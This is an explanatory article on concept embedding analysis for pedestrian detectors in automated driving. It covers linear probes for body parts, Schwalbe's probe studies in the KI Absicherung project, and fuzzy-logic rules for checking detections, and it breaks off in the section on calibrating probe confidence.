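# Checking whether pedestrian detectors use body parts: concept embedding analysis and what it can prove

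## What a pedestrian detector computes, and what "for the right reasons" can mean

A pedestrian detector is a neural network that takes a camera image and returns boxes around the people in it, each with a confidence score. Automated vehicles need such detectors to decide when to brake or steer. Engineers train them on large sets of street images in which annotators have marked the people. Training pushes the network towards the right boxes but doesn't determine which parts of the image it responds to, which could be, for example, the person's head and legs or the pavement underneath.

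Concept embedding analysis is a family of methods for checking whether a network contains information about a given concept. A concept is something a person can name and point to in an image, here mostly a body part. An analyst trains a small extra model to predict the concept from the numbers inside the network. If the small model succeeds, the network contains information about, say, legs or heads. German research on automated driving, much of it around a project called KI Absicherung ("AI assurance"), proposed this as safety evidence. The hope is that a detector that recognizes people by their bodies will still recognize them on streets where it hasn't been tested.

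### From image to boxes

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with one number for red, one for green and one for blue. The first layer of a convolutional network contains a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights, often three pixels by three, that slide across the image. At every position, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. It usually replaces negative sums with zero, then writes the results into a new grid called the filter's activation map. The map's values are high wherever the image resembles the pattern in the weights, such as a vertical edge.

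The next layer does the same to the first layer's maps, and so on through dozens of layers. The maps get coarser, so one position in a deep layer corresponds to a large patch of the image. They also become numerous. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) studied a layer of the general-purpose detector YOLOv6 that has 512 maps.

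The last part of the network turns deep activation maps into predictions. Dreyer and colleagues write a detector as a function

$$f: \mathbb{R}^n \to \mathbb{R}^{N \times (n_c + 4)}$$

A pedestrian detector takes $n$ numbers as input and outputs $N$ candidate boxes, each with four coordinates and a score for each of $n_c$ object classes. If "pedestrian" is the only class, each box has five numbers. Most detectors then discard boxes that duplicate a higher-scoring one and boxes whose score falls below a chosen threshold.

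A pedestrian detector describes each person it finds with five numbers, four for a rectangle and one for a confidence score. None of them describes body parts. A woman in full view and a man visible only from the chest up behind a parked car both come out as a rectangle and a score, perhaps 0.93 and 0.71. Ordinary training doesn't require more detail, since the labels are also boxes. In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of the field, Schwalbe (2022) explains that the concepts of most interest are those the final output leaves out, and uses body parts in a pedestrian detector as an example.

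To score a detector, testers compare its boxes with the annotators' boxes. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, did this for eight detectors on 194,909 labelled pedestrians from 31 European cities. They counted a predicted box as correct if the area it shared with a labelled box was at least half of the area the two covered together. A missed pedestrian is a labelled person whom no predicted box matches in this way, and the miss rate is

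$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{missed pedestrians}}{\text{found pedestrians} + \text{missed pedestrians}}$$

The miss rate depends heavily on the score threshold. Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight detectors, missed 1.2% of people when every box counted and 10.8% when a box needed a score of at least 0.75. For ALFNet, the same change raised the miss rate from 7.2% to 60.6%. A miss rate therefore means little without its threshold, and lowering the threshold generally reduces misses but increases false alarms.

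### Concepts, probes and concept vectors

Schwalbe defines a semantic concept as a notion that natural language can describe. For image networks, she adds the practical condition that annotators must be able to label an image or image patch with it. Concepts can therefore be whole objects, their parts, materials, textures, or properties of the scene such as rain.

Now take one position in a layer with $K$ filters. The layer's activation maps supply $K$ numbers there, $a_1, \dots, a_K$. A linear probe for "leg" gives each number a weight and squashes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

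$$p = \sigma(w_1 a_1 + \dots + w_K a_K + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A value of $p$ near 1 means "leg here". The analyst fits the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ on images with labelled legs, while the detector itself stays unchanged. (Some probes give one answer for a whole image instead of one per position.)

The list of weights $(w_1, \dots, w_K)$ is called the concept vector because it gives a direction in space. If the $K$ numbers are the coordinates of a point, then points from legs should lie on one side of a flat boundary and all other points on the other side. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to that boundary, as Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*. In this picture, a leg does not need its own filter, because a weighted mixture of many filters can hold the information.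 Analysts mostly keep the probe linear so that it stays easy to inspect, since explaining one opaque network with another would gain little.

### Right because of the scene

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. Pedestrians in street photographs mostly stand on pavements and crossings, so a network could lower its training error by raising the pedestrian score wherever a narrow upright shape stands on a pavement. Its boxes would nearly always be correct on ordinary streets, and the shortcut would fail only when somebody was in an unusual place, such as the hard shoulder of a motorway.

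Street scenes seem to contain this kind of information. *Hidden Footprints* (2020), a paper on predicting where people could walk, describes earlier work by Chien and colleagues, who digitally removed some pedestrians from labelled images and used the edited images to detect the missing pedestrians.

The clearest demonstration of a detector being right because of the scene involves frisbees. Dreyer and colleagues used a method that traces the score of a single detection back through the network and divides the credit among the activation maps. When YOLOv6 correctly detected frisbees, some of the credit went to maps that respond to dogs. When they painted the dog out of one of these pictures, the detector missed the frisbee.

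Person detections show similar traces. In the same network, Dreyer and colleagues found maps that contributed to "person" detections and responded to kites, horses, beaches or surfboards. Motzkus and colleagues used concept vectors on a different detector and traced individual "person" detections to surfboard, stop-sign and ski features. These are selected examples, so they show that this happens but give little indication of how often.

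Some evidence also suggests that person detection relies comparatively little on companion objects. Dreyer and colleagues found that switching off person-related maps harmed surfboard detection more than switching off surfboard-related maps harmed person detection. They attribute this to the training data, where 97% of surfboards appear with a person but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard, so no single companion object is much of a guide to people. This is less reassuring for a detector trained only on street scenes, where nearly everyone appears with a road.

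Newer detectors still depend on context. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) pasted objects onto new natural backgrounds without changing the objects' appearance. They tested five detectors on 30 classes, including vehicles, animals and furniture. The number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, while false alarms fell. These increases are relative to each detector's original number of misses, so a detector that missed few objects before may still find most of them. Pasting can also leave traces that disturb a detector, although Zlotnikov and colleagues report a similar dependence on context in unedited photographs. Their analysis suggests that the detectors mostly failed to form a usable candidate box, rather than forming one with a low score. If the same is true for pedestrians, lowering the score threshold would not recover many of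 the missed ones.

A detector can still legitimately use context. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, a paper on reducing this kind of bias, notes that context becomes crucial for human vision too when the view is ambiguous or partly blocked. A driver at dusk, for example, uses the bus stop to make sense of the dark shape beside it. A more workable reading of "for the right reasons" is therefore that a clearly visible body should be enough for a detection, wherever it is. The phrase can't sensibly mean "without any help from the scene".

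### Four claims

Even on that reading, "the detector recognizes people by their body parts" can mean at least four things:

1. Body parts are **encoded**: a probe can read them from the activations.
2. The detector **uses** them: changing the body-part information inside the network changes the boxes or their scores.
3. It uses them **sensibly**: heads and legs count towards a person when they should, and a missing leg does not veto a person who is otherwise in plain view.
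4. It detects people **reliably**: it misses few enough of them in the conditions where the vehicle will drive.

It's tempting to slide from the top of this list to the bottom, and each step needs evidence of its own.

Encoding a feature is different from using it. Dreyer and colleagues point out that a strong activation does not show whether the network used a feature or the feature was merely present in the image. In a picture of a horse and rider, for example, maps for the rider can be highly active even when the output under study concerns only the horse. When they switched off maps one after another, starting with the most active maps generally damaged the output less than starting with those their tracing method had credited most. Use also varies in degree. Switching off the dog-related maps lowered the raw frisbee score by only about 6% in images that contained a dog, although erasing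 the dog itself had made the detector miss one frisbee entirely. Saying only that a detector "uses" legs leaves out the size of the effect, which is most of what a safety engineer would want to know.

A detector can also use body parts badly. Suppose its person score depends heavily on legs. A probe would show that the detector represents legs, and an intervention would confirm that they affect the score, yet the detector would miss people standing behind parked cars and might draw a box around trousers on a shop rail. Judging whether a detector uses body parts sensibly requires a definition of sensible use, for example a rule that wherever there is a head there is a person.

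A detector that uses body parts sensibly can still be unreliable, because at night or at long range the camera may capture too little of a body for it to respond to. Conversely, a detector that relies on pavements can achieve a very low miss rate on a test set full of pavements. The miss rate measures what matters, but only for the scenes tested. Hüger (2021), in *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving*, a talk from Volkswagen and its software company CARIAD, argues that test driving alone will not make safety plausible, because the driving environment is open-ended and contains situations that nobody has anticipated. Evidence about a detector's reasons would help with such situations by giving grounds to expect that its successes will carry over to scenes outside the test set. Within the test set, this evidence adds little to the miss rate.

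Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* gives a detection rate above 99% as an example of a usual safety expectation and states that current networks do not meet it. Cascade R-CNN falls just short, detecting 98.8% when every box is counted, on a demanding benchmark with many partly hidden people. The later sections test the steps between the four claims.

### KI Absicherung and the two safety standards

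KI Absicherung ran from 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2022. The VDA, the German car industry association, initiated the project, and Volkswagen led it. *Safe AI for autonomous driving* (2022), a press release from Fraunhofer IAIS, which coordinated the science, gives a total budget of 41 million euros, including 19.2 million from the German Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action. The consortium had 24 partners, including the carmakers Audi, BMW and Opel, suppliers such as Bosch, Continental and ZF, and several universities and research institutes. Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance* counts 28 partners, which matches the 24 plus four external partners mentioned in Bär's *KI Absicherung*, a participant's account.

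The project aimed to develop a method for verifying the safety of AI-based functions in highly automated vehicles. *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI* (Blank, 2022) describes the goal as an industry consensus on how to find, measure and reduce the insufficiencies of an AI function. The results were meant to support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

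The partners used pedestrian detection as their worked example because missing a pedestrian can kill someone, and people in city traffic appear in more poses, clothes and surroundings than any specification could list. According to *KI Absicherung*, the project page of partner institute fortiss, established assurance processes do not transfer easily to machine learning, so the partners needed one complex function for which to develop a complete chain of argument.

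Two safety standards shaped the task. As Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, and Hüger explain, manufacturers use ISO 26262 to control the risk from malfunctions, meaning faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. They use ISO 21448 to deal with functional insufficiencies, which are limits of the intended design that can lead to unsafe behaviour under conditions such as fog. A detector trained on examples fits the first standard badly because it can miss a person without any faulty hardware or code, and the second because nobody can list in advance every condition under which it will fall short.

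Hüger classes such a miss as a functional insufficiency, which places most of the problem under ISO 21448. The project partners built several versions of the detection function, from two-dimensional boxes to estimates of body pose, and generated synthetic street scenes to train and test them. They also developed and evaluated roughly 80 techniques for measuring or reducing weaknesses. One line of work was the use of human concepts, which Schwalbe reviewed while at Continental, with partial funding from the project.

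## Probing a finished detector for body parts

Safety engineers write their requirements in words. They might reasonably require a pedestrian detector to respect the rule "Heads are usually attached to a person", but none of the numbers inside the detector is labeled "head", so they have nothing to check the requirement against. The fullest case for using probes to solve this problem is in Schwalbe's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, written partly within KI Absicherung.

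A carmaker could instead train the detector to output heads and legs alongside its boxes. That would require labelling body parts across the training set and training a new network, which might behave differently from the one already tested. With a probe, the analyst needs part labels only for the probe's own training images, and the evidence is about the network that will go into the car. The probe is also small, with 513 numbers for a layer of 512 filters. Because its output represents a named body part, engineers can use it in a written rule.

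A popular alternative is the heatmap, a picture of which pixels mattered most for one detection. In her review of the field, Schwalbe objects that a heatmap explains only one image or a few. An assessor could look through hundreds of them and still not know whether the network represents legs in general, or how its representation of legs relates to that of arms. A concept vector applies to every image, so the analyst can score it on a whole test set and compare it with other concept vectors. Other methods search the activations for recurring patterns and leave people to name them. These are useful for exploring a network, but an engineer checking a requirement about heads has to look for heads specifically.

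Finding a body-part concept in a detector proves rather little, and the argument for probing is strongest when the probe finds nothing. Schwalbe's example is a person behind a parked car with only the face visible. Suppose two photographs of that street are identical except that the face appears in only one, so the detector should report a person only in that photograph. A detector whose layers hold no information about the face must give the same output for both and will get one wrong, so a missing face concept would be a real safety finding.

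A failed probe doesn't prove that the concept is missing. The detector may encode it in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up, or the analyst may have trained the probe badly, which turned out to matter a great deal.

### From single filters to weighted mixtures

In *Network Dissection*, the first method in this line of work, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether individual filters already correspond to things people have words for, with no additional training. They ran networks on images from the Broden collection, in which annotators had marked objects, parts, textures, materials and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each filter, they enlarged the activation map to the size of the image, kept only the areas where the filter was most active, and compared those with the marked areas. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a workshop paper on the same method,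 defines the score as the total overlap of the two areas across all images divided by their total union. If a filter's most active areas mostly fall on legs, it counts as a leg filter.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, objected that this favours cases that are easy to interpret, which may reveal little about how the network usually works. They found that most concepts needed several filters and that many filters helped encode several concepts. So they gave every filter a learned weight, which produces the linear probe described earlier. They also tried a probe that keeps only a few filters. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still used single filters, full Net2Vec and Net2Vec with 16 filters as baselines, the last being the number Fong and Vedaldi had recommended for objects.

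Net2Vec did badly on parts of objects, however, with average scores below 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This suggested that legs and arms would be hard to find in a pedestrian detector, either because the networks represented parts poorly or because the probes were poor at finding them.

The probes for body parts followed an experiment on traffic signs. In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020) trained a small classifier to distinguish 15 kinds of German traffic sign. It reached 98.2% accuracy, and they then looked inside the network for representations of the digits on speed-limit signs. A network that can distinguish a 30 sign from a 50 sign presumably has to represent the "3" and the "5". Because the signs follow a standard layout, they could place the digit labels automatically.

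Schwalbe and Schels first had to enlarge the probe's input to a window three positions wide and four high. According to the figures in Schwalbe's dissertation, a single position in the layer they chose responds to a patch of at most 18 by 18 pixels, and effectively to much less, while a digit measures 12 by 18. The lower halves of a "3" and a "5" look the same, so a probe that covers only a fragment of a digit can't distinguish them.

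Then they varied how they trained the probe. With binary cross-entropy, the standard error measure for yes-or-no predictions, the probe for the digit "3" scored 0.094. When they first trained the same probe on a balanced set of windows with and without the digit, it scored 0.473. The network, the layer and the digit were identical in both cases. Anyone who had stopped at the first number would have concluded that the classifier barely represents a "3". Training the probe directly on a version of the overlap score gave 0.325 without any such preparation, which suggested a simpler remedy. (The same paper contains an early template for a safety argument built on such checks.)

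Cropped, centred signs are among the easiest images to work with, and a digit always has the same shape. People are harder because they bend, turn and disappear behind cars.

### One probe, step by step

Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, moved on to body parts and to larger networks. She kept the Net2Vec design. For the concept "leg" and a layer with $K$ filters, the probe works as follows:

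1. At each position of the activation maps it computes the weighted sum of the $K$ activations plus the offset. The weights are the same everywhere, which makes this step a convolution with a 1×1 filter. The result is a coarse grid with one number per position.
2. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, so that each pixel gets an average of the nearest grid values, with closer ones counting for more.
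3. It applies the sigmoid function to the value at every pixel.
4. It marks a pixel as "leg" if the result exceeds 0.5. Since the sigmoid of 0 is exactly 0.5, these are the pixels where the interpolated sum is positive.

The outcome is a mask, a black-and-white image with the supposed legs in white. To score it, Schwalbe compared it with the true mask using the set IoU, where IoU stands for "intersection over union". If $M_i$ is the true mask for image $i$ and $P_i$ the predicted one, then

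$$\text{set IoU} = \frac{\sum_i |M_i \cap P_i|}{\sum_i |M_i \cup P_i|}$$

where the bars count white pixels. The sums run over many images before the division, so an image without any legs adds nothing to the numerator but still adds its false alarms to the denominator. (In practice Schwalbe computed the score for small batches of images and averaged the results.)

In a made-up example, the test images have 10,000 pixels in total and legs cover 400 of them, or 4%. A probe that finds every leg pixel and no others scores 1. A probe that marks 400 pixels, half of them on legs, scores $200/600 = 0.33$. A probe that marks every pixel catches all 400 leg pixels, but the union is 10,000 pixels, so it scores $400/10{,}000 = 0.04$.

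This is why Net2Vec's part scores meant nothing. Schwalbe reproduced the averages below 0.05 and pointed out that an all-white mask could achieve them. A score in that region gives no reason to think that the probe has found anything, and equally no reason to think that the network lacks the concept. (An eye covers far less than 4% of most pictures, so 0.04 would be a somewhat better result for eyes than for legs.)

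Net2Vec's error weighting may help explain the failure. According to Schwalbe, Net2Vec weighted each pixel's error by the share of the opposite class, to stop the many background pixels from outweighing the few that matter. In the example, each leg pixel gets a weight of 0.96 and every other pixel 0.04, so the two groups carry equal total weight ($400 \times 0.96 = 9{,}600 \times 0.04 = 384$). A probe that has learned nothing then minimizes its error by outputting 0.5 everywhere. Since 0.5 is also the threshold, a slight increase in its output turns the entire mask white.

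Schwalbe replaced this with the Dice loss, which for one image is

$$\text{Dice loss} = 1 - \frac{2 \sum M \cdot P}{\sum M + \sum P}$$

Here $P$ holds the probe's values between 0 and 1 before the threshold, and the sums run over all pixels. In the example, an all-white mask has a loss of $1 - 800/10{,}400 = 0.92$, and the half-right mask has a loss of 0.5. Background pixels that the probe correctly leaves black add nothing to the sums, so the probe can lower its loss only by covering the legs and little else.

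She made several other changes after comparing settings on two networks with the Broden images:

- The optimizer Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately, took the place of plain stochastic gradient descent.
- The batch size went from 64 images to 8, and the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001. Five passes through the data were then enough.
- A preparatory step disappeared. Net2Vec had set all but the highest 0.5% of each filter's activations to zero, and finding the cut-off required the activations for the whole dataset in memory at once. Leaving this out made no noticeable difference to the scores, and it made large detectors feasible.

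In the dissertation, Schwalbe reports that unweighted cross-entropy does slightly better than the Dice loss if the analyst tunes the final threshold instead of fixing it at 0.5.

### Five body parts in three networks

Schwalbe used the repaired method to test three publicly available networks. AlexNet and VGG16 are image classifiers trained on ImageNet, so they name the main object in a picture but don't draw a box around it. Mask R-CNN is a detector trained on MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. None of the three is an automotive pedestrian detector. The concepts tested were leg, arm, foot, hand and eye. "Head" wasn't included, although Schwalbe uses it to illustrate the method and it is probably the body part most often visible when a pedestrian is behind a parked car.

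MS COCO has keypoints, which are the coordinates of joints and facial features that annotators clicked on, but no outlines of arms or legs. Schwalbe turned the keypoints into masks by drawing lines between joints for arms and legs, and dots for eyes, hands and feet. Hands and feet have no keypoints of their own, so a "hand" is a dot on the wrist and a "foot" is a dot on the ankle. The width of the lines and dots is 2.5% of the person's height in the picture, or of the image height if she couldn't estimate the person's.

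To estimate that height, she scaled up from the length of a body part, such as the shin, using standard proportions for an adult of 1.7 metres. A limb can look shorter than it is, as when an arm points at the camera, but not longer, so she took the largest available estimate. Schwalbe found by inspection that the estimates were right to within about 10%. But they are too large for children, whose body parts come out oversized, so she warns against using the masks to train any model for critical use. When a car hides part of a leg, the keypoints don't mark the car's edge, so the drawn leg can extend over the car.

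These stick-figure masks make the scores hard to interpret. If a real leg is twice as wide as the drawn line, a probe that outlines the leg perfectly scores only 0.5. The best achievable score is below 1, but nobody knows by how much.

Schwalbe nevertheless found that the parts were generally well represented, much better in Mask R-CNN than in the two classifiers, and mostly best in the later layers. The exceptions were hands and feet in the small networks. She suggests the rough labels and the coarse activation maps as reasons. VGG16 received images of 224 by 224 pixels, and each position in the deepest layer tested stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The hand of a person as tall as the image is a dot less than 6 pixels wide. The later layers may well hold the richest information about hands, but their activation maps are too coarse to trace a dot that small.

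The scores for that study appear as curves, but Schwalbe gives numerical scores in her dissertation for Mask R-CNN and for EfficientDet D1, another general-purpose detector. She trained these probes with cross-entropy. The table shows the best layer for each part, first with a threshold of 0.5 and then with a tuned threshold.

| Body part | Mask R-CNN, at 0.5 | Mask R-CNN, tuned | EfficientDet D1, at 0.5 | EfficientDet D1, tuned |
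|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg | 0.264 | 0.326 | 0.246 | 0.310 |
| Arm | 0.254 | 0.330 | 0.242 | 0.305 |
| Foot (ankle) | 0.132 | 0.210 | 0.059 | 0.142 |
| Hand (wrist) | 0.119 | 0.184 | 0.069 | 0.150 |
| Eye | 0.424 | 0.436 | 0.296 | 0.340 |

A leg score of 0.33 corresponds to the half-right mask in the worked example. That is far above what an all-white mask could reach, so these detectors clearly encode legs, but the resulting outline is imprecise. The tuned thresholds all lie between 0.16 and 0.32 because leg pixels are so rare that a probe trained without class weights rarely outputs a value above 0.5.

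Eyes get the best results in both detectors even though they are the smallest of the five parts, so size alone can't explain the poor results on hands and feet. Eyes may do better because they look much the same in most photographs, whereas a wrist may be under a sleeve or in a pocket. The annotations may also contribute, because annotators marked the eye itself but used the wrist as a stand-in for the hand.

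Probes could also read arms and legs from the two classifiers trained on ImageNet, although its thousand classes include no general class for people. Evidently a network can encode body parts without being trained to detect pedestrians. A good probe score on a pedestrian detector is therefore weaker evidence about how it finds people than it might seem.

Schwalbe also concludes that small parts such as eyes and wrists have their best layer earlier in a network than large parts such as arms and legs. Her figures for the two detectors only partly support this. In both, the wrist's best layer is exactly as deep as the arm's, and the leg's is as early as the eye's. Depth still affects the scores, so an analyst who probes just one layer can easily pick the wrong one. In DeeplabV3, a network that assigns a class to every pixel, leg probes scored 0.12 in an early layer and 0.42 in a late one, and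 eye probes scored 0.10 and 0.35.

### Are similar parts close together?

Once each part has a concept vector, the analyst can compare the vectors with each other. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{\|v\| \, \|w\|}$$

which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Length plays no role.

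Schwalbe argues that a network's encoding of concepts should match what people know about them, so that an arm is more like a leg than like an eye. The distinction matters for safety because arms and legs can suddenly stretch out and make a person take up more room, while the eyes stay close to the middle of the head. If a detector encoded all these parts as equally similar, it would seem not to have learned this difference, and it might be responding to something superficial, such as dotted patterns on clothing.

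In the 2021 study, Schwalbe found what one would hope for. No pair of parts had a negative similarity. Eyes differed most from the rest, hands were close to arms, and feet were close to legs. In the later layers all the parts were further apart, which fits with the better scores there, since vectors that are further apart should be easier to tell from one another. (Separate training runs can produce different vectors for the same part, so she averaged the similarities over several runs.)

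Much of this could come from the way she drew the masks. An arm is a line that ends at the wrist, and a hand is a dot on that same wrist, so the two probes learned partly from the same pixels and would tend to end up with similar vectors in almost any network. The leg and ankle masks overlap in the same way. All five parts also sit on people, so every probe can improve by responding to people in general, which pushes all similarities above zero. The distance between eyes and limbs is harder to explain this way. A better test would use masks that don't overlap, or compare arms with arm-shaped objects that aren't part of a body.

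### Near and far pedestrians

The title of the 2021 paper asks whether a network represents a nearby person's leg in the same way as a distant person's. If it had separate representations, one might be worse, and the detector could be unreliable at certain distances without the overall score showing it.

Schwalbe grouped people by their estimated height as a fraction of the image height. The "far" group covers 0.2 to 0.38, the "middle" group 0.38 to 0.71, and the "close" group 0.71 to 1.33, where the picture cuts off part of the body. For each body part, each group had more than 10,000 annotations for training and 300 for testing. She could estimate a height for only about 46% of the annotated people, mostly because the others had too few keypoints.

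She began with probes trained on people of all sizes, in all three networks, and scored them on each size group separately. The scores differed by no more than she expected from the metric, since an error of a few pixels lowers the score more for a small leg than for a large one. That is a fair reading, but a real weakness on distant people could produce the same differences, and the set IoU can't distinguish between the two explanations.

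For AlexNet and VGG16 she also trained separate probes for each group. If far legs had a direction of their own, a probe trained only on far legs should beat the general probe on them. The separate probes did no better than the general one, and sometimes scored lower. This is the best evidence in the study that the representation is at least partly shared, because it doesn't depend on comparing scores across sizes.

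She then compared the vectors themselves. In the best layers, each size group's vector had a cosine similarity of more than 0.7 with the general vector, and the "far" group's vector deviated the most. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would be almost at right angles, so the vectors have a lot in common but still differ noticeably. In the dissertation, Schwalbe adds that the "far" and "close" vectors were consistently the least similar pair, though still similar.

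Finally, Schwalbe looked for the mixture of the three specialized vectors that came closest to the general one. Even the best mixtures never exceeded a similarity of 0.95, so they were at least 18 degrees away from it. She takes this to mean that training on a single size loses some information. In her dissertation she mentions a second explanation, that the three groups together don't cover all of the training data. That seems quite likely, since more than half of the people have no height estimate.

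The study also answered the question about window size from the traffic-sign experiment. Schwalbe gave some probes in AlexNet and VGG16 a window that matched the size of the part, such as 0.3 by 0.1 of the person's height for a leg. Scores improved somewhat, but the best layer rarely changed. She concluded that a single position is enough in networks of this kind. This is convenient because vectors from windows of different sizes can't be compared.

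She concludes overall that the networks represent body parts mostly independently of size. The shared directions support this for the two classifiers, but the only evidence for Mask R-CNN, the one detector, is the first test, which is also the weakest.

The range of distances matters even more for driving. With a camera that covers 40 degrees vertically, a 1.7-metre person fills a fifth of the image height at about 12 metres and 0.38 of it at about 6 metres. "Far" in this study would then mean 6 to 12 metres from the car, and Schwalbe discarded anyone who appeared smaller. A car at 50 km/h covers 12 metres in less than a second, so the test leaves out pedestrians far enough away for the car to brake comfortably after detecting them. Extrapolating the results to them would be rash, because the "far" group already deviated most.

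### Detectors trained on street scenes

The dissertation comes closer to the intended use by testing two detectors for road traffic. Both use the SSD architecture, built on VGG16. One was trained on computer-generated street scenes made for KI Absicherung, and the other on A2D2, Audi's published collection of real driving images. Schwalbe trained probes for six keypoint-based body parts on about 19,000 samples from the MS COCO masks and averaged ten probes for each part and layer.

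In the detector trained on generated scenes, the best scores were 0.28 for legs, 0.25 for eyes, 0.22 for arms, 0.18 for ankles, 0.17 for noses and 0.09 for wrists. In the detector trained on A2D2, they were lower for every part, from 0.20 for legs down to 0.06 for wrists. So both driving detectors encode legs and arms to some extent, but less distinctly than Mask R-CNN does. The scores may be lower partly because the probes were tested on images such as holiday photos and living rooms, while the detectors were trained only on street scenes. Training and testing the probes on street images would show how much of the difference this explains.

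Schwalbe also sees a link between probe scores and the quality of the detector. On average, the probes did about 1.5 times better in one detector than in the other, and she reports that the detectors' precision differed by about the same factor. If this link held in general, it would be valuable because it would connect a network's internals to the performance that safety engineers care about. But her caption for the comparison names the A2D2 detector, which had the lower probe scores, as the more precise one. Either she swapped two labels or higher probe scores went with lower precision. Even with the labels resolved, the comparison covers only two detectors, which differ in their training images as well as their precision. Testing the link properly would take a dozen or more detectors of varying quality, all trained on the same images.

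## Checking detections against rules about body parts

To tell whether a detector missed someone in a particular image, an engineer has to compare the probe's output with the detector's boxes in that image, because the probe's set IoU doesn't measure this. If the probe finds an arm where the detector has drawn no box, one of the two is probably wrong. The comparison needs no extra labels.

In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) turned this comparison into a method for testing detectors against written rules. Their main example is "Heads and limbs belong to a person". A detector that breaks this rule may fail when only a few of a person's body parts are visible. According to Schwalbe, earlier safety work with concept vectors looked at how similar two concepts are or how strongly one affects another, but a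 rule can join any number of concepts with "and", "or" and "if".

### The rule as a formula

The method checks the rule separately at every pixel $p$:

$$F(p) = \text{BodyPart}(p) \rightarrow \text{PartOfPerson}(p)$$

$$\text{BodyPart}(p) = \text{Eye}(p) \lor \text{Arm}(p) \lor \text{Wrist}(p) \lor \text{Leg}(p) \lor \text{Ankle}(p)$$

$$\text{PartOfPerson}(p) = \exists q:\ \text{Person}(q) \land \text{CloseBy}(p, q)$$

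The arrow means "if … then", $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and", and $\exists q$ means "there is a pixel $q$ such that". In words, if a pixel shows a body part, there must be a person pixel close by. The list contains the five parts that Schwalbe and colleagues tested, so the eyes are the only part of the head it includes.

The detector and the probes output scores rather than plain "true" or "false", so Schwalbe and colleagues use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The arm probe's value at each pixel is already in this range and serves as the truth value of Arm($p$). For Person($p$), each pixel inside a predicted box gets that box's confidence score, and all other pixels get 0. Where boxes overlap, fuzzy "or" combines their scores.

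Treating the whole box as "person" is crude. If a child walks in front of an adult and the detector boxes only the adult, the child's arms and legs lie inside the adult's box, so the rule doesn't flag the missed child. The rule can only reveal missed people who are at least partly outside everyone else's box.

Suppose that at one pixel the arm probe outputs 0.8, the other four probes output 0 and the person value is 0.1. Logicians can read "if $a$ then $b$" as "not $a$, or $b$", where "not $a$" is $1 - a$. Fuzzy logics compute "or" in different ways, so the truth value depends on the choice of logic. The alarm value is one minus the truth value.

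| Logic | "Not $a$, or $b$" | Truth for $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.1$ | Alarm value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | $\min(1,\ 1 - a + b)$ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Gödel | $\max(1 - a,\ b)$ | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Product | $1 - a + ab$ | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Boolean, threshold 0.5 | true if $a < 0.5$ or $b \geq 0.5$ | false (0) | 1 |

Boolean logic first rounds both inputs to true or false. If the arm value falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the Boolean alarm falls from 1 to 0, while the Łukasiewicz alarm falls only from 0.41 to 0.39.

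Fuzzy logic also has a second reading of "if $a$ then $b$", which in product logic is $b/a$, capped at 1. In the background, this reading can give a low truth value when there is no reason for concern. With an arm value of 0.02 and a person value of 0.01, it gives 0.5, while "not $a$, or $b$" gives 0.98. Schwalbe and colleagues found that the second reading caused many false alarms, even after they set probe values below 0.005 to zero, so they dropped it.

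### What "close by" is for

Because deep activation maps are coarse, an enlarged probe mask tends to spill over the edge of the person. Without some tolerance, the spilled pixels break the rule even if the box is perfect. One version of the "close by" relation is a bell curve,

$$\text{CloseBy}(p, q) = e^{-d(p,q)^2 / (2\sigma^2)}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two pixels and $\sigma$ sets how quickly closeness fades. Beyond a fixed distance, the value is 0. Schwalbe and colleagues tried a setting in which a pixel four pixels away counts as close to a degree of 0.8.

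Suppose the pixel from the example has a neighbour at that distance with a person value of 0.9. In product logic, "and" multiplies, so the neighbour contributes $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. The pixel itself contributes 0.1. Schwalbe and colleagues use the largest contribution as the value of "there is a pixel", so PartOfPerson is 0.72. The rule's truth rises from 0.28 to $1 - 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.72 = 0.776$, and the alarm value falls from 0.72 to 0.224.

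This tolerance improved the results for single pixels but needed a lot of memory. The main experiments therefore used the simplest version, in which a pixel is close only to itself, and averaged alarm values over larger areas to deal with stray pixels.

### Why the confidence values need calibration

A probe is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the pixels it scores 0.8 for "arm" should show an arm. If only 30% do, the alarm value of 0.72 in the example looks serious, but most such alarms will be false. The rule also combines numbers from separately trained models, so 0.8 from the arm probe should mean the same as 0.8 from the leg probe.

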